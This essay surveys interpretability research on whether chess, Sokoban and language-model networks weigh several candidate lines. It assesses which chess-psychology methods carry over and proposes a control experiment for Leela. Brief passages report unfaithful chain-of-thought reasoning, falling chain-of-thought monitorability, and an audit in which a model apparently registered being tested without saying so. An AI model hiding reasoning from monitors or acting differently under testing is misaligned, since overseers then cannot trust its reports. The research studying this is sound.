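| Eight-layer transformer, trained from scratch | 3 steps |
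| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after further training on the puzzle | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026), given examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

The models seem to be limited mainly by how hard it is to discover the method. Models trained directly on puzzles of six to eight steps never rose above chance, but models trained on five-step puzzles solved some with up to eight. When they failed on deeper puzzles, they usually named a later point on the correct branch, as if they had traced it only partway back. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead because their training mixed easy and hard puzzles.

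### Several paths in one continuous thought

Some models make more than one pass before they answer. In *latent reasoning*, a model feeds its final activations back in as the next input instead of first turning them into a word. Researchers call each of these intermediate states a *continuous thought*. A continuous thought doesn't have to stand for a single word, so it could in principle represent several next steps at once, which researchers call *superposition*.

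*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could help by constructing a two-layer transformer that determines which points in a graph are reachable from a starting point. Its continuous thoughts hold many search paths at once and extend them together. It needs as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, which is the greatest number of steps separating any two connected points. The best known method for fixed-depth transformers that write out their steps takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points.

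Whether trained models work this way depends on how they learned. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) studied Coconut, a training method that gradually replaces written reasoning with continuous thoughts. They used logic questions that amount to finding a path through a graph. For example, given that every dax is a wug and every wug is a blicket, the model must decide which of two categories a particular dax belongs to.

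They first used Coconut to further train models that had already learned ordinary language. The final answer dominated the thoughts from the beginning, with no sign of a search moving along the path. Removing every thought lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. These models had apparently learned to find the answer in a single pass and carry it through the thoughts.

Small models trained only on a simplified version of the task, with no previous language training, behaved differently. In their thoughts, the correct next step had the highest probability, but other possible next steps also had substantial probability. In a two-layer model, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

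This is better evidence of stored alternatives, but the drop is hard to interpret. In training, the number of thoughts indicated how far along the path the model's answer should be, so without any thoughts the model may have named a point from the wrong stage. The experiment also removed the correct step and the alternatives together, so it can't show whether the alternatives affected the answer.

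*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) added a control model for the same kind of graph task. The control was trained in the same stages as Coconut but had fixed, learned tokens in place of thoughts, so it couldn't feed its own activations back in. It still produced the pattern that earlier researchers had taken for breadth-first search, in which probability first spreads over several points and then concentrates on those leading to the answer.

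| Model | Graph questions: with thoughts | Without | Arithmetic: with thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the graph questions, Coconut's thoughts looked like a search over several paths but barely affected its accuracy. In arithmetic, its accuracy depended heavily on the thoughts, but Aswal and colleagues rarely found two different intermediate results in them. These experiments used models based on GPT-2, so larger models may behave differently.

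A mixture of likely next words doesn't necessarily represent different lines either. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested Soft Thinking, a method that feeds a language model a weighted blend of words in place of the most likely one. The blends often combined punctuation marks or prepositions, and a choice between two kinds of bracket, for example, isn't a choice between two solutions. The model's later layers also processed the blends almost exactly like the most likely word.

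### Two rhymes before the verse begins

The best-known evidence for alternatives in a large language model comes from poetry. In a rhyming couplet, the second verse (meaning a line of the poem, as distinct from a line of moves) must rhyme with the first. A model that writes one word at a time could choose the rhyme when it reaches the end of the second verse, or choose it at the start and write toward it.

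Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of the second strategy in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave the model a first verse ending in "grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." To trace where "rabbit" came from, they built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million *features*, many of which respond to a recognizable concept, such as a particular word.

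Features for the rhyming sound activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token, the invisible character that ends the first verse. The model had not yet written any of the second verse.

The team then changed these features in the original model:

- They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", at one token at a time. This affected the final word only when they did it at the newline.
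- They suppressed "rabbit" alone. The model then chose earlier words that suited "habit" instead. Normally the "rabbit" features help to produce "like", which prepares the comparison with a starving rabbit.
- They injected "rabbit" or "green" at the start of the second verse in 25 other poems. The verse ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

These interventions show that a planned word can shape the whole verse. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their copy of the network missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They present the case as proof that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how often the model uses it.

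### Planning and improvisation in open models

Other researchers can't examine Claude's internals, so they have looked for the same mechanism in models whose weights are public. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 of these models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of first lines ending in one rhyming sound, did the same for a second sound, and subtracted the first average from the second. Adding 1.5 times this difference at a single token made most models use the second sound about as often as they normally rhymed correctly.

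The intervention also changed the words before the rhyme. Gemma 2 9B normally ended one couplet with "where true joy will sing", but after the team steered it toward words like "night", it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

In another test, the team removed the first verse and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All the models chose the original rhyming sound more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt called for a rhyme. The remaining words must therefore have made that sound more likely. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal and occurs even in models with a billion parameters.

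Successful steering is weaker evidence of planning because it often works best at the last word of the first verse. Changing the activations there is much like changing the word that the model has to rhyme with. A model that improvised, attending to that word only when it reached the end of the second verse, would also produce the new rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe a rhyming mechanism of this kind in the Qwen3 models, which they tested up to 14 billion parameters. When features detect that the second verse is about to end, they direct the model's attention back to the end of the first. The model retrieves the rhyming sound and only then chooses a word.

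Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether steering made the model write toward the new rhyme. They had the steered model finish the second verse from two openings, the original one and one written under steering. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the opening written under steering didn't lead to that rhyme any better than the original did. They conclude that the models often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom shape the verse around it.

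The same models do plan over very short distances. When the prompt describes someone who handles financial records, the 14-billion-parameter model activates features for "accountant" before it writes "an". Suppressing those features makes "an" less likely.

These results can be reconciled with those of Maar and colleagues. One test requires only that the model's words point to the rhyme slightly more often than chance, while the other requires the model to adapt when an experimenter changes its target.

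In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested separately whether the newline contains the coming rhyme and whether the model uses that information. Probes could read the rhyme from the newline in several model families, most clearly in the larger models. They then replaced the activations at the newline with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Only one of the tested models, Gemma-3-27B, reliably changed its rhyme. In that model, the rhyme information moves from the last word of the first line to the newline around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. In the other models, including much larger ones, the newline had almost no effect, and the last word continued to determine the rhyme.

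In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) ran an experiment like Anthropic's on four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. The models had to write the last verse of a four-verse poem, and Jacopin injected a word at the newline just before it. In 703 of 720 cases, the injected word became the first word of that verse, and the rhyme at the end didn't change. Jacopin looked for features that directly produce a word, so the search might have missed a plan stored in another form. Replacing all the activations at the newline doesn't depend on finding such features, and it hardly changed the rhyme either.

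| Study | Model | Effect of changing the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The injected word ended the verse 70% of the time |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | The new rhyme appeared up to 63% of the time |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Almost none |
| Jacopin | Four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 verses, against 4 without the change |

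Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma uses the newline and the 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't. The figure for Gemma is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%, because it comes from only five pairs of couplets.

### Two words or two lines?

In Claude, "rabbit" and "habit" are possible endings for a line of verse that rhymes with "grab it". The model could activate both just because they rhyme, without representing the words that would lead to either one. Similarly, a chess player can notice two possible checkmating patterns before calculating the moves that lead to them.

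The link from "rabbit" to "like" shows that Claude uses one of these endings to choose an earlier word. To show that it follows two lines, researchers would have to find it also preparing words that lead to "habit" while "rabbit" is still its first choice. Claude's switch to "habit" when the team suppresses "rabbit" doesn't show this, because the model could start preparing for "habit" only after "rabbit" is suppressed.

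There is also no clear evidence that "rabbit" and "habit" compete. In the Sokoban network, rival directions suppress each other, but Lindsey and colleagues report that features for the candidate words strengthen the features that finally produce "rabbit". If the "habit" features do this too, the two candidates support each other, perhaps because they sound so similar. A simple check would be to suppress only "habit", which should strengthen "rabbit" if the words compete.

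It can also be useful for a language model to represent several possible future words without choosing the best one. Its basic training rewards accurate probabilities for the next word, which depend on everything that might follow. In a made-up example, a sentence about someone who handles financial records could continue with "accountant" (40%), "bookkeeper" (35%) or "treasurer" (25%). A model that follows only the most likely word should write "an", while one that adds up all three possibilities should give "a" a probability of 60%.

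Such a model would use several futures to choose its next word, which single-line lookahead can't do. But it would add up their probabilities rather than compare how good they are, so it still wouldn't be searching over alternatives the way a chess program does.

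## Which chess-player methods carry over to networks

Psychologists can't observe a player's candidate moves, so they infer them from things they can record, such as speech, gaze or thinking time. These inferences rely on the fact that people say one thing at a time, look at one place at a time and usually need longer to do more. Networks don't share all of these limits, so a method that works for players may need changes to work for a network, or may not work at all.

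### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a *chain of thought*. This text looks much like a transcript of a player thinking aloud, and a coder could count the candidate moves in it the same way. But the usual defense of thinking aloud, that speaking doesn't change the course of a person's thoughts, doesn't apply to language models. Each new word a model produces depends on everything it has written so far, so the text helps to determine the answer. The coder can also see a comparison only if the model writes out both lines, and can't see what the model works out within the single pass that produces each word.

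The unwritten part of models' reasoning seems to be growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A model's omissions may not be random either. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If a chess-playing model did something similar, it might write at length about tempting mistakes and barely mention what led it to the right move.

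Explanations written after the choice are even less trustworthy. Van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg note in *The Think Aloud Method* (1994) that an architect who describes from memory how a design came about may give a tidy version based on the methods taught in architecture school. A language model has been trained on plenty of chess commentary and can also produce a tidy account of how it chose a move.

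Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested such explanations on 200 endgame puzzles. If an explanation contains the real reasons for a move, a reader should be able to work out the move even without seeing its name. Parfenova therefore masked the direct mentions of the move and asked other language models to identify it. On 50 of the puzzles, they succeeded this often:

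| What the second model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and explanation of a different puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Without the name of the move, the explanation gave the readers little information beyond the position. The test is harsh because both readers are weak at chess and often failed to name any move. A grandmaster might recover more from the same text. The players that wrote the explanations were weak too. In the three most common types of ending, only about half of GPT-4.1-mini's moves were legal. Still, these results don't support using an explanation as a record of what the model considered.

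The format of an explanation can also determine in advance how many candidate moves it discusses. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) includes an input template with slots for a required best move, other first moves, win rates and follow-up analysis. An explanation based on such a template will discuss several candidates regardless of how the network chose its move.

With written reasoning, though, an experimenter can change the transcript and let the model continue from there, which is impossible with speech. *Lie to Me* also describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. An experimenter could do the same to one branch. Suppose a model has written that c7 loses in Réti's position. If changing that verdict to a win makes the model play c7, the model was using the verdict. With this check,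 the thinking-aloud method carries over to models that reason in writing, but explanations after the fact do not, at least for counting candidates.

### Tools that translate activations into text

A chess network like Leela produces no text, and a language model's text shows only part of its computation, so researchers have built tools that describe activations in English. The best known is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It has two parts, both made from copies of the language model under study. The first turns the activations at a single point into a short description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

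Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but they still found the descriptions useful. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model seemed to register that it was being tested but didn't write this in its output.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that rebuilding activations accurately from a description shows only that the description identifies them. A library's shelf mark similarly picks out one book without describing its contents. Šekrst and Geld compare the problem to people's reports about their own minds, which can differ from the process that governs their behavior. One example is the chess players who said they were looking for a shorter checkmate while their eyes stayed on the familiar one.

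Some evidence supports this worry. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev's decoder, whose descriptions pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes still classified the same activations better than the decoder did.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report more mixed results in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. On the positive side, descriptions of a model's activations can contain information missing from the model's own answers. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself.

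But the descriptions often contain significant errors, and better training doesn't always make them more useful for this purpose. In one test, the model had to answer a mathematics problem immediately, so any working had to happen inside the network. The descriptions mentioned a plausible technique more often early in training and less often later, even though the rebuilt activations kept getting closer to the originals. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may remove information that contributes little to rebuilding the activations. Information about a candidate move that the network considered and rejected could easily be of this kind.

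The standard tool also reads only one layer. Bazzani and Mossing tried it on models that had learned not to reveal a secret word. For six of these words, the tool was more reliable at recovering the word from an earlier layer than from the one it was trained on. A count of candidates based on one layer would miss any that the network had already dropped or had not yet reached. Their improved version reads many layers at once.

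An accurate description of a network's activations can still leave open whether the network uses the information described. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. That standard is sensible for a claim such as "the activations contain a plan to move the king to g7", but the paper explicitly doesn't extend it to what the network later does with the information.

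*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that. A program collected unexpected behaviors in real conversations, then edited the prompts to find their causes. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the program renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether a given edit would change the behavior. Its predictions were no better with any of three activation-reading tools, including a natural language autoencoder, than with the conversation alone. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

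This weakness matters here because our question is also about causes. A description that mentions both Kg7 and c7 doesn't show whether the loss after c7 raised the logit of Kg7.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using these tools to change activations as well as describe them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described Claude's activations at the end of the first verse of a couplet, and the description included a plan to end the next verse with "rabbit". According to Šekrst and Geld, the team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the network. The verse then ended with "mouse" about half the time, which shows that activations at that point can determine the rhyme. The original description could still be wrong, because adding "mouse" might work much like adding an instruction to the prompt. Šekrst and Geld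 raise this objection about a similar experiment.

Other tools produce single words instead of sentences. One is the *Jacobian lens*, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that recovered intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original in their tests, though they present the work as preliminary.

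Anthropic uses activation-to-text tools in its own monitoring, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The same caution should apply to using them to count candidate moves. For language models, the method carries over as a way to suggest which lines to test. The standard tool doesn't work on Leela because it needs a copy of the model that can write English.

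Training may make models' self-reports more accurate. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their own behavior, and the models also improved in settings that the training hadn't covered. Researchers could train a chess-playing language model to predict whether it would still choose Kg7 if c7 won, then test the prediction by changing the position so that c7 wins.

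### De Groot's coding rules

De Groot's counts of different first moves, fresh starts and returns need only an ordered record of first moves, which could come from a chain of thought, a logit lens or probes in a recurrent network. These counts therefore carry over to networks, but whoever codes the record has to settle two questions that don't arise with speech.

A pause or general remark could show that a player was starting again on the same move. Activations contain no remarks, so the coder needs another sign, such as a decoded line that returns to its first move and continues with a different reply. De Groot's string of letters records one move at a time, whereas a network can represent two at once. Suppose probes give two first moves the following strengths, and the coder treats anything above 0.3 as active (the numbers are invented).

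| Tick | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

A coder who writes down only the stronger move at each tick gets A A B B A, which counts as three starts on two first moves, with one return to A. But A stayed active throughout, and the apparent return was only a change in the ranking. A coder who records every active move gets two starts, no returns and four ticks in which both moves were active.

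The threshold affects the result, so the coder should choose it before seeing the data. Van Someren and colleagues describe a good example of this order in Ronald Hamel's study of the architects. Hamel first modelled the design process, then derived the coding scheme from that model, and only then sorted the fragments of speech.

The coder also has to decide what counts as considering a move. The grading instructions in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) require written chess reasoning to include something specific to the position, such as a concrete continuation. A remark that a move is a check is not enough. An equivalent rule for decoded moves would require evidence of the reply or the follow-up as well as the first move. This would probably exclude most of the captures that rank first in Leela's early layers.

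Averaging over layers or ticks could hide a move that the network quickly rejects. Similarly, when Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over longer stretches of text, a secret word that showed up mainly at one point became harder to recover.

### Eye movements and attention

A player's eyes point at one place at a time, so they follow a single path across the board. Attention weights resemble gaze in that they show which squares a head draws on, but they give no single path, because all the heads in a layer act at once. Leela computes about 1.5 million attention weights for every position, so an experimenter who looks for a head that links two particular squares will often find one.

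A large weight also need not mean a large influence. What square i receives through one head is

Σ_j a(i, j) · v(j),

where a(i, j) is the attention weight and v(j) is the information that the head takes from square j. Suppose one square has a weight of 0.9 but its v has a size of only 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a v of size 5. The first contributes 0.09 and the second 0.5. The square with a ninth of the attention contributes more than five times as much, and later layers may ignore either contribution.

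Attention also differs from gaze because, by the middle layers, the activations at a square contain information from elsewhere on the board. When L12H12 attends strongly to an empty square where a rook might land two turns later, the information it retrieves isn't about what stands there now.

Gaze records can show that a player never looked at a crucial square, but a low attention weight doesn't show that a network ignored it. Information about the square can travel through another head or through a third square, and in Leela it can also affect the attention weights through smolgen.

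*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute over whether attention explains a network's behavior to 2019 papers by Jain and Wallace and then Wiegreffe and Pinter. We don't need to settle that dispute here, because an experimenter can delete an attention weight and see what happens, as Jenner's team did with L12H12. The method carries over if researchers use attention to decide where to intervene and treat the result of the intervention as the evidence.

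### Thinking time and time pressure

Measuring thinking time doesn't carry over to networks that answer in one pass. A player can move at once or think for twenty minutes, while Leela runs the same fifteen layers for an obvious recapture as for a deep sacrifice, so its response time contains no information about the position.

The layer at which the favorite move stops changing does not reliably show how much the network has worked out. Leela often favors the right capture from the first layer because it favors captures in general, and the last layer may overturn a good move because of a preference for safety.

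Networks that can take extra steps have something like thinking time. The Sokoban network even takes extra time unprompted, by walking in circles before it pushes a box. As with people, the extra steps could go into a new branch or into extending the same one, so the experimenter has to vary the number of branches and their length separately. If a network works out branches one after another, adding rival branches of equal length should increase the number of steps it needs. If it extends them together, adding branches should matter much less, although longer branches will take more steps in both cases.

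If branches compete, a network should also take longer over close decisions, even when it has already traced both routes completely. In the simplified Sokoban calculation, each route's new value was twice its old value minus its rival's old value, so the gap between the two triples at every tick while their sum stays the same. The weaker route reaches zero after three ticks if the routes start at 1.0 and 0.9, but after five if they start at 1.0 and 0.99.

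The length of a language model's written reasoning can substitute for thinking time as a measure, but it becomes less reliable as models do more of their work without writing it out.

Time pressure carries over with changes, mainly to recurrent networks. It has two counterparts. One is early exit, in which the experimenter takes the answer from a layer before the last. Leela loses about 600 Elo points if it stops one layer early. This isn't quite like hurrying a player, because a hurried player still knows how to make a move, whereas Leela's output stage receives activations in an unfamiliar form. The other is changing the number of pauses in a recurrent network, which is a closer match because the network already has to act after every three ticks.

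### Listing moves on request

Asking a policy network for its candidates means reading off its most probable moves. Such a list exists for every position, whatever the network has computed. When Parfenova had the language model Qwen2.5-32B score possible moves, it ranked the puzzle's solution first 24.5% of the time and in the top three 55.5% of the time. This ranking doesn't show that the model worked out three lines. Leela's list doesn't show which moves it examined either, because Leela was trained to imitate how a tree search divides its visits.

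A language model can also answer the request in words, but the request may lead it to produce candidates it would not otherwise have considered, as it can with people. Even irrelevant text in the prompt can affect the choice. Parfenova added explanations of other puzzles to the prompt and had Qwen2.5-32B score every legal move. The share of puzzles in which the solution ranked in the top three fell from 42% to 26% with brief explanations, and from 40% to 22% with explanations in the style of a calculation.

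An experimenter can keep a request to list moves from affecting a model's choice by running the model twice, once with the request and once without. But the list may then describe a different computation from the one that produced the choice. Listing on request doesn't carry over to networks as a way to count the moves examined, though it is still useful for selecting positions with two likely first moves, as Cruz did.

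### A second task and a misleading first idea

A second task, such as tapping keys, keeps part of a chess player's mind busy. In a network, the experimenter can disable a component instead, which is far more precise but assumes that the component has one main job. Erasing everything a network has stored about its routes harms performance whether it holds one route or several, so the method carries over if the experimenter removes only the connections between branches, as Taufeeque's team did in the Sokoban network.

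The Einstellung experiments carry over more directly. They compare two nearly identical positions, one in which a familiar solution works and one in which it doesn't, and a network can receive both. For the human players, the familiar checkmate was inferior only because it took five moves instead of three. Leela's value output distinguishes only wins, draws and losses, so both checkmates count simply as wins. The positions should therefore be adjusted for a network like Leela so that the familiar move leads to a draw and the unfamiliar one to a win.

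The experimenter also needs a measure of familiarity. A much weaker network's top move would be a reasonable choice, since it is likely to reflect simple patterns. If Leela misses the win only when the familiar drawing move is available, the familiar line has interfered with the winning one. The experimenter has to compare the winning move's probability with that of a third move, because removing a strong rival raises the winning move's probability even without interference.

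Similar experiments already exist for language models. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and checked whether the answer changed. This directly tests whether the habit of following the square caused the mistake. A judge who read only a description of the activations had to infer the cause, and further training and improvements to the description tool helped little after the early stages.

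Karvonen's code example works in the same way, with the parameter names suggesting a familiar but wrong reading.

### Search models fitted to moves

Van Opheusden's team fitted a model of tree search to people's moves in four-in-a-row. Researchers could fit the same kind of model to a network, and the data would be much better because a network gives a logit for every legal move, rather than the single move a person makes, in as many positions as they want to test.

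Depth and breadth would be hard to separate even with better data. A tree ends in 729 positions whether it has three moves at each of six turns, nine at each of three, or 27 at each of two. If deeper and broader search improve the choice by similar amounts, the chosen moves will look alike. The researcher would again need positions in which the trees predict different moves, and a single-line model to compare them with.

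Leela's policy learned to match the results of a tree search, so a search model should predict its moves quite well even if Leela itself doesn't search. In that case, the good fit would describe the program that trained the network. This is less of a concern for the Sokoban network, which learned by trial and error. The method carries over, with changes, as a way to generate predictions that an experimenter can test inside the network.

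### Reruns and changes inside one branch

All of these methods benefit when a test can be repeated exactly. Psychologists often have to compare different people or different positions, because a player remembers earlier attempts. A network with fixed weights carries nothing over from one run to the next if the experimenter clears the prompt or resets its memory. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the experimenter has to compare probabilities or collect many answers. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 answers for each prompt.

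The greater advantage is that the experimenter can intervene partway through the computation. Patching makes it possible to interfere with one branch after the network has had time to work out part of it, without changing the position.

Šekrst and Geld use an example from Anthropic to show why changing a network's internal features gives stronger evidence than any report. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis of its features suggested that the network first represented Texas and then used it to find Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A different answer could have shown that the analysis was wrong. Šekrst and Geld add that this check isn't fully independent because the features come from an approximate copy of the network, but the answer came from the original.

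Karvonen and colleagues barred their predictor from making such changes because it could have used them to find out the answer instead of predicting it. That reason doesn't apply to someone studying whether a network compares lines, since their aim is to find out the answer.

| Method with players | Counterpart in networks | What it assumes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | Chain of thought | The written lines affect the answer | Carries over with changes: edit the text to check |
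| Explaining a move afterward | Explanation written after the choice | The explanation reflects how the model chose | Does not carry over |
| Describing thoughts | Activation-to-text tools | The description is true and the network uses what it describes | Carries over with changes, for language models: test each claim |
| De Groot's coding rules | The same counts on decoded moves | Each decoded move stands for a line | Carries over, if the coder allows several moves at once |
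| Eye movements | Attention weights | Weight means influence | Carries over with changes: delete the weight to check |
| Thinking time | Extra steps | More steps mean more lines or longer ones | Carries over to recurrent networks, but not to one-pass networks |
| Time pressure | Fewer steps or early exit | The output stage still works normally | Carries over with changes |
| Listing moves | Most probable moves | Probable moves are the ones examined | Does not carry over |
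| A second task | Ablation | The component has one main job | Carries over with changes: cut links between branches |
| Einstellung positions | Paired positions with a familiar but worse move | The pair differs in only one line | Carries over |
| Models fitted to choices | Search models fitted to logits | Different searches produce different moves | Carries over with changes: test the predictions inside the network |

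## An experiment that could decide the question

Filling in the cross-effect table requires changing the outcome of each line separately, one position at a time. The chess experiments so far have not done this, although the necessary methods exist. The experiment proposed below combines these methods to study Leela. It starts with networks whose method of choosing moves the experimenter already knows, to check that the test detects comparison in a network that compares moves and not in one that doesn't.

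### Control networks with known methods

The experimenter first writes four programs for a simplified form of chess, such as endings with few pieces and lines of three moves. One program extends a single line, one scores several lines separately, one compares them in parallel, and one compares them in turn. All four propose moves and score final positions by the same rules. The experimenter then trains small networks to work like each program.

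Training the networks to copy the programs' moves is not enough. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers learned to approximate Stockfish's evaluations of moves, well enough to solve difficult puzzles, without any explicit search. A network could imitate the comparing program in the same way. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) proves that 12-layer transformers can carry out several standard tree searches exactly, but it does not show that ordinary training would produce those searches, so we also can't assume that a network will learn to search just because it can.

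Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained networks on a program's intermediate steps as well as its answers. They assigned each step to a part of the network, such as an attention head. During training, they replaced one intermediate value in the program with its value from another input, made the matching replacement in the network, and penalized the network if the two outputs differed.

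Suppose the lines after A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0, and the experimenter replaces B's value with 5 from another position. Using the rules from the cross-effect table, the network should learn these responses:

| Program | Logits of A, B, C before | Logits after |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lines | 3, 2, 0 | 3, 5, 0 |
| Compared in parallel | 1, −1, −3 | −2, 2, −5 |

The one-line program has no value for B, so there is nothing to replace. The program that compares lines in turn has a value for B only when A fails, so its training must include many positions where A fails.

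With this method, the network can still do some of the work in parts where activations are never replaced. Gupta and colleagues developed a stricter version that also replaces activations in the parts that should play no role and penalizes any change in the answer. They trained their main networks until both kinds of replacement gave the right result in 100% of validation cases. Without the stricter rule, parts outside the intended mechanism often affected the output. Even with it, setting some of those parts to zero still changed the output, either because zeroing is an unreliable test or because the networks don't completely follow the intended algorithm.

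Building a chess program into a network would be harder than anything Gupta and colleagues tried. One of their more complex networks, which works out which of two names should complete a sentence, has six layers with four attention heads each. The experiment would therefore have to start with very simple chess endings.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that findings about purpose-built networks depend strongly on how researchers trained them, so each program needs several networks, trained in different ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) says that such a network should remain about as capable as the networks it stands in for, which here means playing the endings about as well as an ordinary network of the same size.

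Someone who doesn't know which network is which applies the tests to all 20 networks, five per program. If that person can't sort at least 18 correctly, the tests aren't ready for Leela. A high score on a standard measure can't replace this check. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), one automatic method for finding a network's mechanism got a perfect score for preserving the network's behavior, yet it selected none of the attention heads that earlier research had identified.

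### Positions whose lines can change separately

Each test position has three sensible first moves, A, B and C. One clear line follows each move, and the three lines use different squares. For each line, the experimenter prepares a small edit to the board that changes the line's outcome, for example by moving a defender to a square where it can stop the final checkmate. A matching *placebo edit* moves the same piece about as far, to a square where it affects none of the lines. The experimenter uses Stockfish to check that each edit changes only the intended outcome, and a weak network, as in the work of Jenner and colleagues, to check that simple pattern matching treats the edited positions alike. Some edits should improve a weak line instead of spoiling a good one.

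Cruz needed edits that spoiled both lines at once, so this experiment needs new edits. Suitable positions will be rare, as they were for Cruz, but a program could create more by rearranging a few pieces in positions from real games.

Selecting positions by Leela's own probabilities could bias the answer. The experiment could therefore use three equal groups: positions where Leela's top moves have close probabilities, positions where one move is the clear favorite, and positions chosen without looking at Leela's output. The results for each group should appear separately.

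Some positions should also give the opponent a real choice, as Réti's does. Suppose a first move A wins against replies R and S, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0. The experimenter can edit the board so that R, S or both draw instead. The table shows the change in A's value for three ways of handling replies.

| Edit | Follows only R | Takes the worst outcome | Averages the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
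| R now draws | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| S now draws | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Both draw | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A conventional search program takes the worst outcome. The test works only if R is still the obvious reply after the edit to S. Otherwise, a network that follows one reply might switch to S.

### Three measurements

The first measurement is the cross-effect table. The experimenter runs Leela on the original board and on each edited board, records the raw logits, and subtracts the effect of the matching placebo edit. This requires no change inside the network, so Leela produces all the activations by itself.

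To see whether B's outcome affects the choice between the other two moves, the experimenter calculates

D = (logit of A − logit of C, after the edit to B) − (logit of A − logit of C, before it).

D can rise because A's logit increased or because C's decreased, so the experimenter should also check each logit separately, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

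The second measurement uses a probe that receives the landing square of A, B or C and predicts the player's next move in that line. Its training examples must include lines that Leela rejects, with Stockfish supplying the correct follow-ups. Training the same probe on a network with random weights shows how well it can predict without anything Leela has learned. Patching the activations on the decoded square tests whether Leela uses the information stored there.

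The third measurement tracks which lines the probe finds in each layer after an edit to the board refutes the leading move, A. If Leela compares moves in turn, the probe should find A's line first and B's in later layers. A one-line network might instead follow B from the start on the edited board, in which case A's line would never appear. This would distinguish the two networks even though B's outcome would matter only on the edited board in both.

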